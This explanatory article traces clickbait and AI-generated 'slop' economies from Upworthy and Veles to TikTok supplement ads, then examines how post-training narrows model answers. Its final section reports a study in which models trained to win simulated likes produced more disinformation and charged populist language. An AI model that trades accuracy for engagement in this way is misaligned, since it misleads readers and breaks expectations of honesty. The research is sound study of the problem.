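The 2014 change was the first to explicitly target clickbait. El-Arini and Tang (2014), in *News Feed FYI*, described a survey in which, 80% of the time, people preferred headlines that helped them decide before clicking whether to read the article. They admitted that clickbait did well in the feed because it got many clicks. Facebook still relied on user behaviour, but began to look at what people did after clicking. If they came straight back, or neither liked nor commented, it took this as a sign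 that the article had disappointed them.

That test could also penalise honest publishers. Digiday pointed out that somebody can read a short news item in seconds and return to Facebook satisfied. A site that gave the football score in its first line would therefore look more like clickbait than one that buried it under ten paragraphs.

The 2016 change avoided this problem by looking at wording, but it penalised whole publishers. The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook moves to crack down on 'clickbait' in news feeds* (2016) reported that publishers who relied on clickbait headlines would appear in fewer feeds and lower down. A publisher with a few bad headlines among many good stories could lose readers for all of them. According to Nieman Lab, Facebook began judging each post separately in 2017.

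### Did the demotions sink Upworthy?

Upworthy had lost almost half its audience by January 2014, seven months before Facebook first demoted clickbait, so the demotion doesn't explain this fall. By the company's own figures, it had 87 million visitors at its peak in November 2013, 68 million in December and 49 million in January. Facebook did not mention headlines when it announced the December change that coincided with the fall.

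Facebook's engineers later explained that people clicked on headlines like Upworthy's without staying long or sharing much. This seems to conflict with The Awl's account of long videos and heavy sharing, though both could be true of different stories. Pariser believed that Facebook wanted to promote its own content instead of sending people elsewhere. There is some support for his view, since Upworthy then began making videos for Facebook, and by 2017 it was reaching about 200 million people a month through the feed, while its own website had about 20 million visitors. Pariser's co-founder, Koechley, doubted that Facebook had set out to hurt Upworthy, according to Business Insider's *Facebook Changed How The News Feed Works*.

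Some publishers gained from the same change. Editors at Mental Floss, a trivia magazine, told Poynter (2014) that Facebook had sent them 3.7 million visits a month in December and January, almost twice November's 1.9 million. Facebook may therefore have been moving traffic from one kind of light reading to another. Another possible cause is that readers were tiring of the format, since other sites were copying it and Upworthy's click rates were falling in its own tests.

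Upworthy's audience kept shrinking after the 2014 demotion. The measurement company comScore, which counts visitors differently from Upworthy, recorded nearly 29 million visitors in the summer of 2014, 13.3 million in May 2015 and 8.5 million in February 2016. Upworthy responded by hiring Amy O'Leary from the *New York Times*, producing original stories and toning down its headlines. When writers promised that a story would make readers cry, O'Leary asked whether they had cried themselves. The company merged with the media group GOOD, but its move to Facebook video left it as dependent on the feed as before. Facebook's 2018 turn towards posts from friends cut publishers' reach again, and by the time Gizmodo reported on the merged company, it had few editorial staff left.

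The 2018 change also hurt publishers with better reputations. Gizmodo reported that Slate's traffic from Facebook had fallen by 81% in a year, and Gizmodo's own by about 75%. The change wasn't aimed at clickbait, so these losses don't show that the earlier demotions misfired, but they do show how vulnerable even established magazines had become to changes at Facebook.

### What clickbait paid for

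Income from light material can also pay for serious work. Pariser told Digiday that Upworthy's founders first used their headline style to draw attention to videos about domestic violence and climate change. The audience those headlines attracted later helped pay for reporters. BuzzFeed, famous for quizzes and lists, did this on a larger scale. Its newsroom won a Pulitzer Prize in 2021 for exposing China's detention camps in Xinjiang.

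BuzzFeed closed its newsroom in 2023, and its founder, Jonah Peretti, said he had been slow to accept that the big platforms would not support free journalism of that quality. Crowd-pleasing material had paid for the reporting while Facebook sent plenty of traffic, but the company had little reason to keep subsidising the reporting once that traffic dried up.

### Veles, and sites built to carry advertising

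The best-known scheme of 2016 operated from Veles, a town of about 45,000 people in what is now North Macedonia. In *How Teens In The Balkans Are Duping Trump Supporters With Fake News* (2016), BuzzFeed's Craig Silverman and Lawrence Alexander traced at least 140 websites about American politics to the town. Young people there copied or rewrote stories, many of them false, from American partisan sites and posted the links on Facebook. Google's AdSense paid them when visitors clicked on adverts, and American visitors were worth several times as much as others.

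Publishers in Veles found their topics by trial and error. Some tried stories for supporters of Bernie Sanders and other left-wing politicians, but found that stories favourable to Donald Trump spread better. One story with an invented quotation in which Hillary Clinton appeared to praise Trump drew about 480,000 shares, reactions and comments on Facebook in a week. The *New York Times'* report on Trump's tax records drew about 175,000 in a month. These two examples don't show how the typical Veles story performed, and most probably reached few people.

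The sites could earn a lot by the town's standards. Samanth Subramanian's *Inside the Macedonian Fake-News Complex* (Wired, 2017) profiles an 18-year-old who earned almost $16,000 from his sites between August and November 2016, when the average local salary was $371 a month. That November, Google and Facebook announced they would bar fake-news sites from their advertising systems, and Google suspended the adverts on his sites.

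There is less evidence that these sites displaced real news. Guess, Nyhan and Reifler (2020) tracked Americans' web browsing around the 2016 election and estimated that untrustworthy sites made up about 6% of the news articles people read. Heavy readers of conservative news did much of that reading. The Veles case is clear evidence that the advertising system rewarded fabrication, even though fabrications were a small part of most people's reading.

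"Made for advertising" sites follow the same business model with blander material. They publish slideshows of celebrities' houses or forgotten film stars, crowd each page with adverts and get most of their visitors by buying cheap links on other websites. Suppose a site pays three cents for a visitor who clicks through twenty slides, each with five adverts. If advertisers pay $1 for every thousand adverts shown, the visit brings in ten cents and the site makes seven. The content only has to keep the visitor clicking, so the site has little reason to spend money on it. Because the stories are harmless, a ban on false news doesn't affect them.

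Advertisers hadn't realised how much they were spending on such sites. In 2023 the Association of National Advertisers, an American trade body, examined $123 million of automated advertising bought by 21 large companies. Made-for-advertising sites received 15% of the money and showed 21% of the adverts. The average campaign ran on about 44,000 websites, far too many to check by hand. Made-for-advertising sites also scored well on standard measures, such as whether an advert was visible on screen.

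The 21% measures adverts shown, not how much people read, so one visitor who sees a hundred adverts in a slideshow counts as much as fifty visitors who see two each. The audit is better evidence that these sites take money from other publishers than that they take their readers. Many buyers began to exclude the sites once they knew what to look for, and the sites' share of spending had fallen to about 6% by the association's late 2024 benchmark.

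### How well does the pattern hold?

These cases suggest a common sequence. A platform offers a cheap way to reach people, someone finds out what its users respond to and produces it in bulk, others copy them, the platform changes a rule, and the producers move elsewhere. The copying and the moving are the most consistent steps. Yahoo and AOL copied Demand Media, many publishers copied Upworthy's headlines, and many people in Veles copied the town's first few sites. After Panda, Demand Media turned to slideshows and to videos for YouTube, which Google owns. After Facebook's changes, publishers returned to search.

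Other parts of this history fit less neatly. Upworthy chose its subjects to support a cause and used measurement mainly to write headlines. Made-for-advertising sites had to pay for their traffic, and it was mostly advertisers who cut them off, without needing a ranking change. The time before a rule change also varied, from about five years for Demand Media to a few months for the Veles sites at their height.

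The sequence may also look more regular than it was, because dramatic collapses get more coverage than companies that adapt. About.com chose its topics by search demand before Demand Media did. After its traffic declined, its owners split it into specialist sites on health, homes and money, spent more on each article, and did well enough to buy the magazine publisher Meredith in 2021. A publisher can choose topics by demand and still succeed and do good work. Demand Media's trouble came from combining that method with a $15 fee and a search engine that, for a while, could not distinguish the results from better articles.

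The cycle has not needed AI to continue. Michigan Public's *The clipping economy* (2026) describes a young man in Antwerp who started out cutting influencers' interviews into short videos on his phone and earned $2,500 within weeks. He now runs a network of 40,000 freelance "clippers", many of whom are paid per view. Clippers rely on other people's interviews, much as Upworthy relied on other people's videos, and the editing takes little time.

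### Where AI generation differs

AI content businesses can use the same signals of demand as their predecessors. They still depend on platforms or advertisers for visitors or money, so a ranking change can hurt them too. The biggest difference is that a failed article costs them much less. At $5 per thousand views, Demand Media's $20 article needed 4,000 views to pay for itself, while a generated article that costs one cent would need two views. Demand Media stopped ordering most new articles when its forecasts worsened, but a producer who spends one cent on each has much less reason to stop, and can abandon a demoted site and start another.

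Labour costs also limited the languages content farms could spread to. When Google extended Panda to other languages, the update noticeably affected 6 to 9% of queries in most of them, compared with almost 12% in the United States, according to Google's *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages* (2011). Content farms had probably concentrated on English, where advertising paid best. A language model can write in dozens of languages at almost no extra cost, so it becomes worth filling small-language markets where a $20 article could never have made its money back.

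| | Search content farms | Social clickbait | Sites built for advertising | AI generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How producers choose topics | Search demand and advertising prices | A cause, then headline tests | What spreads, or keeps people clicking | Much the same: measured demand |
| Cost per item | About $20 | Staff time for a headline and caption | Time to copy or rewrite | Different: often cents for text, more for video |
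| Languages | Mostly English | Mostly English | Mostly English | Different: dozens, at little extra cost |
| Images and video | Freelancers film them | Other people's videos | Mostly copied pictures | Different: made to order |
| Personalisation | Same article for everyone | Same story, best-tested headline | Same page for everyone | Different: a version for each reader is affordable |

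## How do AI content businesses choose topics and make money?

Demand Media had to decide whether an article was worth $20 before anyone had read it, so it used software to forecast demand. A producer who can generate a clip for a few cents can skip the forecast, publish the clip and see whether people watch it. 404 Media's *AI Slop Is a Brute Force Attack on the Algorithms* compares this to guessing a four-digit PIN by trying 0000, then 0001, and so on. Almost every clip fails, but clips are so cheap to make that the method works. One successful short video, in which a creature in a shopping mall turns into a spider and then a giraffe, had 362 million views.

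### Publish first, choose afterwards

Producers typically copy a format that already gets views, generate many versions of it and post them across several accounts. They then make more of whatever the feed promotes and drop the rest. *This 22-year-old college dropout with an AI powered YouTube empire* (Roytburg, 2025) profiles Adavia Davis, whose most profitable YouTube channel, "Boring History", offers six-hour documentaries for people to fall asleep to. His business partner's software gets scripts and pictures from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, adds narration from the voice generator ElevenLabs, and assembles a video for as little as $60.

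Davis rarely invents a format. For example, many channels play a voice reading Reddit posts over Minecraft footage, and he has been trying the same with horror stories. Others copy him too, and he saw scores of imitations within days of posting a promotional video showing how he made his sleep documentaries.

Davis relies on YouTube's statistics where a magazine would rely on an editor's judgement. He cares most about watch time, because "that's the metric that's going to pay you". He works hardest on a video's opening seconds, down to the colours and the first facial expression. In some compilations he has flashed a spider on screen for a split second so that viewers rewind to check what they saw. In short clips he has misspelled words so that people stop to correct him. Both tricks game the statistics, which record a rewind the same way whether the viewer is confused or fascinated.

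Long watch times don't always come from tricks, though. Davis says many of his viewers are asleep, and a dull video that sends someone to sleep may be what they wanted.

Audience statistics arrive after publication and record only how people reacted, so nothing in the process checks whether a clip is true. *Truth, a casualty in Meta's content monetization program* (Docot, 2026) describes PH News Now, a Philippine Facebook Page that appeared in April 2026. Within weeks, it was posting clips of an AI-generated newsreader urging parents to register for nonexistent school grants of up to 10,000 pesos. Six clips, each posted twice, drew more than 1.5 million views and thousands of followers, and a large following is one of Meta's requirements for payment. Docot also found at least five other Pages that kept their paid status after fact-checkers had repeatedly flagged them.

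Some producers automate most of the work. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting accounts "Agentic AI Accounts", and counted an account as one if its ten latest posts all consisted of AI-generated imagery. Some of these accounts repeat a single format with small changes, such as realistic footage of Donald Trump as a toddler. Others switch formats as trends change, or mix AI images with stock footage to illustrate shocking stories. Such accounts had posted 121 of the 140 AI videos the researchers found in TikTok search results in June 2025.

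A later study, AI Forensics' *Prompt, Upload, Repeat* (2025), followed 354 of these accounts for a month. The accounts published more than 43,000 posts, mostly AI-made, and collected 4.5 billion views. That is an average of about four posts a day per account and 105,000 views per post, although a few hits may have drawn most of the views.

### Topics from the news and from a chatbot

News events are attractive topics because people are already interested in them. Craig Silverman, who helped expose the Veles sites in 2016, found more than 100 foreign-run Facebook Pages using AI to spread false claims about celebrities. Silverman (2025) reports in *Celebrity slop* that dozens of Pages began posting hoaxes about Stephen Colbert when CBS announced it was cancelling his late-night show. One Page got over 200,000 reactions, comments and shares for an invented story that Colbert and the broadcaster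 Rachel Maddow were planning a show together.

The same happened with bigger news in 2026. Content mills made thousands of patriotic reels about the US war against Iran (Wilkins, 2026, *Facebook Is Letting Accounts Commit Stolen Valor Using AI Slop*). AI-generated "news" channels on YouTube drew huge audiences with invented stories about Democratic-run states collapsing (Stan, 2026, *AI “news” channels are flooding YouTube with blue-state doom*).

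A producer can also ask an AI model for a topic. Latin Times retells a WIRED interview with a 22-year-old medical student in India who wanted to earn money from an AI-generated influencer. A chatbot told him that a generic one would compete with "a million other models" and suggested aiming at a particular audience. He created the persona of Emily Hart, a conservative American nurse, and says he made thousands of dollars.

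### AI images on Facebook Pages

Researchers had documented this business on Facebook before cheap AI video arrived. In *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth*, DiResta and Goldstein (2024) studied 125 Pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. They found the Pages by searching for captions that many Pages reused, looking at connected Pages and following up users' complaints. The median Page had 81,000 followers in April 2024, and the images had hundreds of millions of views. One picture of a kitchen, from a former cooking Page, had 40 million views and was among Facebook's most viewed posts in the third quarter of 2023.

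Houses and cabins were the most common theme, on 43 Pages, followed by children (28), wood carvings (19) and Jesus (13). Many captions asked for sympathy or praise. Pictures of babies, amputees and old people often carried the words "No one ever blessed me". Pictures of imaginary craftspeople beside their supposed work carried the line "Made it with my own hands". One Page used that line for a picture of Jesus as a crab, worshipped by other crabs, and got 209,000 reactions. Pages often posted a few dozen snow carvings, then a few dozen watermelon carvings, then moved on again, which may have been a way to test what worked.

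Some Pages used the pictures to send people to other websites, which they linked in the first comment. These sites were often crowded with adverts, and some seemed to consist mainly of AI-written text. Scam Pages offered products that did not exist or tried to get people's personal details, while apparently fake accounts chatted to potential buyers in the comments. Other Pages posted many unlabelled AI images but showed no clear evidence of manipulation.

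Most commenters did not mention that the images were AI-generated, and some congratulated imaginary children on their paintings. Many had probably not chosen to follow the Pages. Between 2021 and 2023, posts from sources that users were not connected to rose from 8% to 24% of Facebook feed views. DiResta and Goldstein suspect that Facebook's ranking algorithm promoted the images because they drew engagement, but they could not test this because they had no access to the algorithm.

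The researchers' sample isn't representative of AI images on Facebook. Nearly all the captions were in English, and the researchers identified AI images partly by visual mistakes, such as a statue with three hands, so they would have missed more careful producers. They also didn't interview anyone who ran the Pages.

### Who makes it, and who teaches them

Koebler (2024), in *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From*, traced AI images to creators in India, Vietnam and the Philippines who learned the trade from YouTube videos and guides sold on Telegram. In one video, a teacher called Gyan Abhishek explains in Hindi how a picture of a starving old man covered in insects can earn money. He says Indian audiences are emotional and will like, comment on and share it. He also shows a Facebook Page of houses shaped like roosters and mushrooms, which gets most of its traffic from the United States, and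 explains that American views pay more.

Higher pay for American views is probably one reason so many accounts about American politics operate from abroad. In November 2025, X began showing where accounts were based. "Ivanka News" was in Nigeria, "Native American Soul" in Bangladesh and "Barron Trump News" in Macedonia, where the Veles sites were also based. 404 Media's *America's Polarization Has Become the World's Side Hustle* blames such accounts almost entirely on platforms' payment schemes. But an account's location doesn't reveal whether its owner uses AI or gets paid, and some owners may have political motives.

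Americans also make this material. A creator in Mississippi says he earns more than $10,000 a month from fictional Facebook posts, written with AI's help to provoke outrage (Michelle, 2026, *Content Creator's AI-Generated Facebook Posts Rake In $10K-Plus A Month*).

Some people also make money by teaching others to produce AI content. Gizmodo found guides for sale on the marketplaces Fiverr and Gumroad, and Telegram channels that supply ready-made English prompts for image generators. Davis offers an online course.

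### How the money arrives

YouTube pays channel owners a share of its advertising revenue, based on how many people watch their videos and see the adverts. Facebook has also paid performance bonuses, which is why Abhishek counts likes. Gizmodo reported that some Facebook posts earned a few cents and others hundreds of dollars, which encouraged people to automate their accounts and post as often as hundreds of times a day.

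These schemes reward the same reactions whether or not AI is involved. X has typically paid Robby Lefkowitz, a well-known provocateur, between $3,000 and $10,000 a month, according to Roytburg (2026) in *One of X's most notorious ragebaiters*. AI lowers the cost of competing for that money. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) notes that the big platforms fund AI slop through creator payments and build tools that make it easier to produce. The platforms have started to exclude some of it. YouTube stopped paying for AI-generated music in December 2026, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music*.

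TikTok's Creator Rewards Program is open only to creators in eight countries, including the United States, Germany and Brazil. *When Polarization Pays* cites findings by Maldita, a Spanish fact-checking organisation, that some creators elsewhere disguised their location to join.

Producers can also sell their accounts. Davis has sold channels with about 400,000 to just over a million subscribers, although he says the buyers rarely know what to do with them. Maldita found that accounts devoted to one politician or cause gather an audience with a single political leaning, which makes them attractive to anyone who wants to reach that audience. TikTok's terms forbid such transfers.

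Some people take accounts without paying. DiResta and Goldstein describe a Page that belonged to a touring band and had about 9,400 followers. In December 2023 it became "Life Nature" and began posting AI images, and within days it had gained more than 300,000 followers. The band's booking agent said somebody had hacked it. The new followers probably included fake ones, which make a Page look more credible.

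### Selling supplements with invented people

In-app shops pay a creator a commission each time a viewer buys a product through a link in the creator's video. The best audience is therefore the one most likely to buy, which may not be the largest.

404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory That Shills Supplements*, published in July 2026, examines Rosabella, a brand that sells beetroot powder and other supplements. Harry Chang, a creator from New Zealand, explained on YouTube how he made a successful video for it. He copied the script from another account and added a suggestion that people in Asia or Africa had long used the remedy. He used Google's video generator Veo 3 to create a woman in a surgical mask and HeyGen to create a speaker on a stage. He then gave the speaker a voice from ElevenLabs and combined everything in editing software.

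The video had 1.3 million views and, according to the title of Chang's tutorial, earned him $67,420. If that figure is right, he earned about $52 per thousand views, whereas Davis's network earns a dollar or less.

Chang picks topics by what people worry about and will pay for. He recommends "elderly health" because older Americans are anxious about their health and buy a lot of supplements. He also makes his AI presenters look old, since he thinks viewers trust people their own age.

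Rosabella did this on a large scale. Its founder, Luca Washenko, said in a promotional video that the company had paid creators more than $400,000 in a month. A job advertisement was for an editor who could produce ten AI videos a day from preset scripts.

In February 2026, Humann sued its competitor Ambrosia Brands, the company behind Rosabella. Humann alleges that Ambrosia coached creators in a private Discord channel, and that hundreds of videos used invented doctors and other AI characters to make unfounded health claims. Ambrosia responds that Humann has offered no facts showing that Ambrosia induced or materially contributed to the creators' conduct. It is unclear whether the marketing was illegal, because American rules on supplements are loose. Rosabella had earlier told 404 Media that it did not use AI-generated accounts to promote its products.

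The New York Times' *An Amish avatar and an AI monk are pitching supplements* (2026) describes another such seller, Modern Antidote, whose owner claims his supplement affects microplastics in the body and plans a clinical study when he can afford one. Some customers said they felt better after taking it, but one called it an "AI SCAM".

### Why volume pays better than care

Paying by the view favours people who make a lot of cheap clips. Suppose a platform pays $1 per thousand views. A video that costs $200 to make then needs 200,000 views to break even, while an AI clip that costs 50 cents needs 500.

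Suppose two producers have $10,000 each. The first makes careful videos, and one in ten gets a million views. The second makes AI clips, and only one in a thousand gets that many.

| | Careful videos | AI clips |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of each | $200 | $0.50 |
| Number made | 50 | 20,000 |
| Hits (1 million views each) | 5 | 20 |
| Views of each other item | 5,000 | 50 |
| Total income | $5,225 | $20,999 |
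| Profit or loss | −$4,775 | +$10,999 |

The careful producer loses money even though each of their videos is a hundred times as likely to become a hit as one of the other producer's clips. The other producer has 19,980 clips fail but still doubles their money, because each hit earns $1,000, enough to pay for 2,000 clips.

By the same arithmetic, the clip producer has little financial reason to improve a clip. The $50 spent checking the facts in one clip could instead pay for 100 more clips, which would bring in about $105 on average. The checking would have to attract about 105,000 extra views to earn as much.

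The result depends heavily on the rate, however. Influencers told 404 Media that Instagram paid $100 to $120 per million views, about a tenth of the rate in the example. At that rate the clips would earn less than $2,600, and the producer would need 80 to 100 hits to break even, compared with about nine at $1 per thousand views.

The example also assumes that every new clip has the same chance in the feed however many others appear, which is unlikely once imitators arrive. Davis admired a Second World War channel whose videos he estimated cost about $110 each. A media company noticed its success and began posting similar videos three times a day, which would cost more than $300 a day at that price. Davis expects individuals to have until about 2027 to make good money from long AI videos before large companies take over.

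### What do they really earn?

Most published incomes come from the people who earn them, and some of those people sell courses or recruit other creators.

| Producer | Reported income | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Davis's YouTube network | $40,000 to $60,000 a month | His statement, plus payout records that Fortune saw |
| Mark Lawrence I Garilao, YouTube | $9,000 in his best month | His statement |
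| Mississippi creator, Facebook | Over $10,000 a month | His statement |
| Chang, TikTok Shop | $67,420 from one video | Title of his own tutorial |
| A Facebook Page in Abhishek's lesson | $100 from one photo | The teacher's guess |

The guess in the last row doesn't fit Abhishek's own figures. He says Facebook pays $100 per 1,000 likes and that the photo had 700, which would make it worth $70. Davis's figure is the best supported. It is consistent with the roughly two million views a day he reports, which means his network earns about 67 cents to $1 per thousand views. The $700,000 a year in the article's headline is revenue before costs, which he puts at about $6,500 a month.

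Estimates for the whole business are less reliable because outsiders have to assume a rate per view, and Davis's rate is about six to ten times the one influencers gave for Instagram. Kapwing, a video-editing company, estimated that YouTube channels that post only AI slop earn $117 million a year from advertising.

Income can also stop without warning. Engadget reports that successful Facebook Pages can make tens of thousands of dollars a month, but that Meta has penalised some creators for content it once rewarded and that others lost money to payment errors. One creator has filed dozens of small-claims lawsuits against the company.

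These figures seldom include people who fail, because those who make thousands of clips and earn almost nothing don't usually get interviewed. Tom's Guide's *'If this 22-year-old made $400,000 over the weekend, why can't I?'* describes a boom in fake AI entrepreneurs, so some of the reported successes may be invented.

### Small creators with an audience

The same tools let some people do work they could not otherwise afford to do. Michigan Public's *'AI slop' videos may be annoying, but they're racking up views* features Mark Lawrence I Garilao, a 21-year-old computer science student in the Philippines who makes cartoons about a kitten and its exasperated father. He picks ideas he finds funny, draws the characters with ChatGPT and animates them with KlingAI. Each clip takes him an hour or two, and he makes one or two a day. In his best month, he earned more than a year's pay in the kind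 of job he expects to get after graduating.

Garilao works much more slowly than accounts that post hundreds of times a day, and nearly 600,000 people subscribe to his channel. Subscribing is a more deliberate choice than letting a clip play, so it is better evidence that people like his cartoons. But he also follows the statistics, and his best month came after he added popular "Italian brainrot" characters, such as a shark in trainers, to his videos.

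AI voices and translation can also help people who are not confident in English reach audiences that pay well. The same synthetic voice can narrate an honest history channel or speak for an invented doctor, so it is hard for a platform to write rules based on the tools alone. In *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, Constantin (2026) reports that some human creators who never show their faces say YouTube's measures against AI slop have hurt them.

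Comments calling his cartoons AI slop used to upset Garilao. He now answers them with a heart emoji and thanks people for their engagement.

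## Do language models lean towards crowd-pleasing material by themselves?

The medical student behind Emily Hart asked a chatbot which audience to aim for, and producers like Davis use AI models to write their scripts. The models' tendencies therefore affect what people see, even when nobody has asked for anything popular.

A language model can end up favouring popular material in two ways. Its developers may have trained it on what human raters liked, which tends to make its answers converge on a few widely accepted ones. Or somebody may have trained it to win an audience by rewarding whatever gets the most likes, which could make its answers more provocative or less accurate.

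### How ratings narrow a model's answers

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. They first train a base model to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text. This model can continue a passage in almost any style or from almost any point of view found in that text. In the second stage, called post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers. Many also have people or other AI models compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. They train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly more often.

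Training on raters' preferences can turn a modest majority among raters into near-unanimity in the output. Suppose a base model, asked for the best climate policy, names wind power, a carbon tax and cheaper trains equally often. Raters prefer the wind power answer to either of the others 60% of the time, or odds of 1.5 to 1. In the standard version of the method, training multiplies the chance of the wind power answer, relative to each of the others, by 1.5 to the power k, where k is how hard the developers push towards high scores.

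| Strength of the push (k) | Wind power | Carbon tax | Cheaper trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 43% | 29% | 29% |
| 4 | 72% | 14% | 14% |
| 10 | 97% | 2% | 2% |

With the strongest push, the model almost always names wind power, although raters chose something else in 40% of comparisons. Developers usually limit k by penalising a model for moving too far from where it started.

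### Which climate solutions survive

Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, looked for this narrowing by comparing the base and post-trained versions of eight families of open models, including Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. They asked each model for one sentence on the best way to deal with climate change, phrasing the request in 64 ways and collecting 50 answers to each. An AI model picked out the key terms from the answers, and the researchers grouped these into 48 topics, partly by hand.

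Post-trained models mentioned renewable energy and energy efficiency much more often than base models, and were less likely to mention social and political approaches, alternative economic systems or nuclear power. Larger models covered an even narrower range of solutions. In the large post-trained versions, the odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times those in the small base versions.

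That figure is easy to misread because it compares odds, not frequencies. If a base model mentioned renewable energy in 20% of its answers, the odds would be 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 45 would raise the share to about 92% of answers, or about 4.6 times as often.

ClimateGPT, a model trained to answer questions about climate change, kept more variety than any of the other post-trained models, though it still neglected alternative economic systems. Peter and colleagues also tested cheap, fast models from leading companies, such as Claude Haiku and GPT-5 Nano, and found them no more varied than the small post-trained models. These models mentioned nuclear power and carbon pricing more often, and alternative economic systems even less. Asking them to brainstorm 15 different ideas before answering helped a little, but it also made them mention clean transport less.

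Peter and colleagues repeated the test with questions about homelessness and poverty. The average distance in meaning between key terms fell from 0.71 in base models to 0.59 in large post-trained ones. The odds of some topics appearing changed as much as they had in the climate change test.

| Topic | Odds of appearing after post-training, compared with the base model |
|---|---|
| Universal basic income | 27 times as high |
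| Retraining workers | 11 times as high |
| Reform of landlords' practices | 1/22 as high |
| Pension reform | 1/27 as high |

Peter and colleagues argue that post-training favours technical fixes over political change. The climate results could support this, but universal basic income does not fit, since it would be a very large political change. The models may simply be favouring whichever proposals people discuss most.

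The study can't show how much of the narrowing comes from ratings, because the post-trained versions had also learned from example answers and the researchers did not separate the two effects. They also gave the base models a sentence to finish, since these models don't reliably follow instructions, and the different wording could account for some of the gap. But the narrowing appeared in two subjects, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one set of questions.

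### A narrower range is not a more emotional one

Post-training made the climate answers drier. One base version of Gemma called for a transformation of society and described climate change as a problem of social and economic justice. The post-trained version recommended a rapid switch to renewable energy along with carbon capture. The base model's answer is more likely to start an argument in a feed, and post-training made such answers rarer.

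The narrower answers are not necessarily worse. Peter and colleagues accept that post-training should make some answers rarer, such as false or abusive ones. Their questions also asked for the best solution, so a model that had a good answer and gave it every time would look narrow. They object to losing ideas they consider valuable, and other people may disagree about which ideas those are.

The larger concern is that millions of people use the same few models. A conventional answer does one person little harm, but if many producers ask the same model what to write about, they will all publish similar things, like the labradors in Chaimanowong's model. A producer can avoid this by asking for something more specific.

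### Training a model to win likes

Producers who want views may not be satisfied with a model's cautious defaults. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), two Stanford researchers tested the effects of training a model to please an audience. They asked two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write social media posts about news articles, with instructions to get the most likes while staying faithful to the facts.

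For each article, a model wrote two posts, and 20 users simulated by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini chose the one they would like. El and Zou then trained the writing model in one of two ways. The simpler method used only the winning posts and the reasoning the model had written before each one. The other also trained the model to predict what the users would say about both posts.

The researchers tested the trained models on 1,024 new articles, comparing each with its untrained version. A larger OpenAI model, GPT-4o, checked the posts for disinformation.

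| | Qwen: contests won | Qwen: disinformation | Llama: contests won | Llama: disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | | 1.66% | | 7.78% |
| Trained on winning posts | 55.4% | 3.97% | 52.8% | 6.64% |
| Trained on winning posts and users' comments | 57.5% | 4.79% | 52.4% | 5.53% |

Qwen's best version won 57.5% of the time, but its disinformation rate nearly tripled. Llama also won more often, but its disinformation rate fell, so training for likes doesn't always make a model less accurate.

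El and Zou's summary reports that Qwen produced 188.6% more disinformation after training. The figure is correct, but it is large mainly because the starting rate was so low. The number of posts containing disinformation rose from about 17 to about 49 in 1,024, or roughly three extra posts in every hundred. Even after training, Qwen produced less disinformation than any version of Llama.

El and Zou average the four relative changes in disinformation for social media posts and get a rise of 71%, which exaggerates the overall effect. The average rate of disinformation rises from 4.7% to 5.2%, an increase of 11%. Averaging the relative changes gives a lot of weight to Qwen because it started with so little disinformation.

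The summary also reports a 16.3% increase in posts that encourage harmful behaviour, from 1.60% to 1.86%, or about three more posts in 1,024. The grader's results varied by more than that when it checked the untrained model's posts three times.

Qwen's increase in disinformation is too large to be chance, but its size depends on the starting rate. El and Zou repeated their experiments with simulated users described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. This time the untrained Qwen's disinformation rate was 2.70%, higher than in the first run, even though the model had not yet learned from either audience. Training with comments again raised it to 4.79%, an increase of 77% instead of 189%. Training on winning posts alone lowered it slightly, to 2.38%.

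The two models changed more consistently when they wrote campaign statements for politicians. El and Zou counted statements with charged populist language, such as "take back" or "fight for the people". The share rose from 26.7% to about 30% for Qwen and from 23% to about 25% for Llama, and it also rose with the second audience. For one candidate, the untrained model wrote about a defender of the Constitution, while the trained versions wrote about the "radical progressive left's assault" on it. Rathje and colleagues found that references to political opponents get more shares on real social media, so the models seem to have learned a technique that also works on people.

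### What simulated users and AI graders can't settle

To test for disinformation, GPT-4o checked only whether a post contained a number that wasn't in the article. In one example, the article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Pakistan, and a trained model wrote that 80 people had died. This test would also flag a post that added a correct figure from elsewhere, and it would miss an invented quotation that contained no numbers. El and Zou compared the grader with human judgments on 20 social media posts, and the two agreed on 18. This is reassuring about obvious cases, but 20 posts are too few to show that the grader can measure a change of three posts in a hundred.

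The simulated users also differ from people using a feed. They saw only the two posts and had to choose one, while real people can scroll past both. They couldn't check the article or remember hearing a different death toll. Some were fictional characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could penalise invented details, which might reduce the problem.

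AI judges may also favour different answers than people do. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) compared seven of them, including GPT-4o-mini, with human voters on the same chatbot answers, and all seven gave length a different weight than the voters did. A model trained on GPT-4o-mini's choices may therefore learn some preferences that people don't share.

El and Zou tested one result on people by showing 38 participants pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one after, and asking which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, almost exactly the rate among simulated shoppers. Each person judged about 24 pairs drawn from the same 49 products, so the result is less certain than it would be with 925 independent judgments.

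This test shows that training on simulated users can produce sales writing that people prefer. It doesn't show that people like the inaccurate descriptions more than the accurate ones, and El and Zou did not test the social media posts on people. They list training on real people's feedback as future work.

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how Meta similarly trained a model to write more engaging adverts by rewarding it according to how real adverts performed. An earlier version had only imitated a selection of good adverts. This confirms that companies have a commercial use for such training, but you can't tell from engagement whether the adverts became less truthful.

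Developers' rules could restrict some of these uses. OpenAI's service rejected the campaign statements when El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on them, but it accepted the sales pitches and social media posts. Training did little to improve that model's posts, which won 51.7% of contests against the untrained version with one method and 49% with the other.

### When real people vote for chatbots

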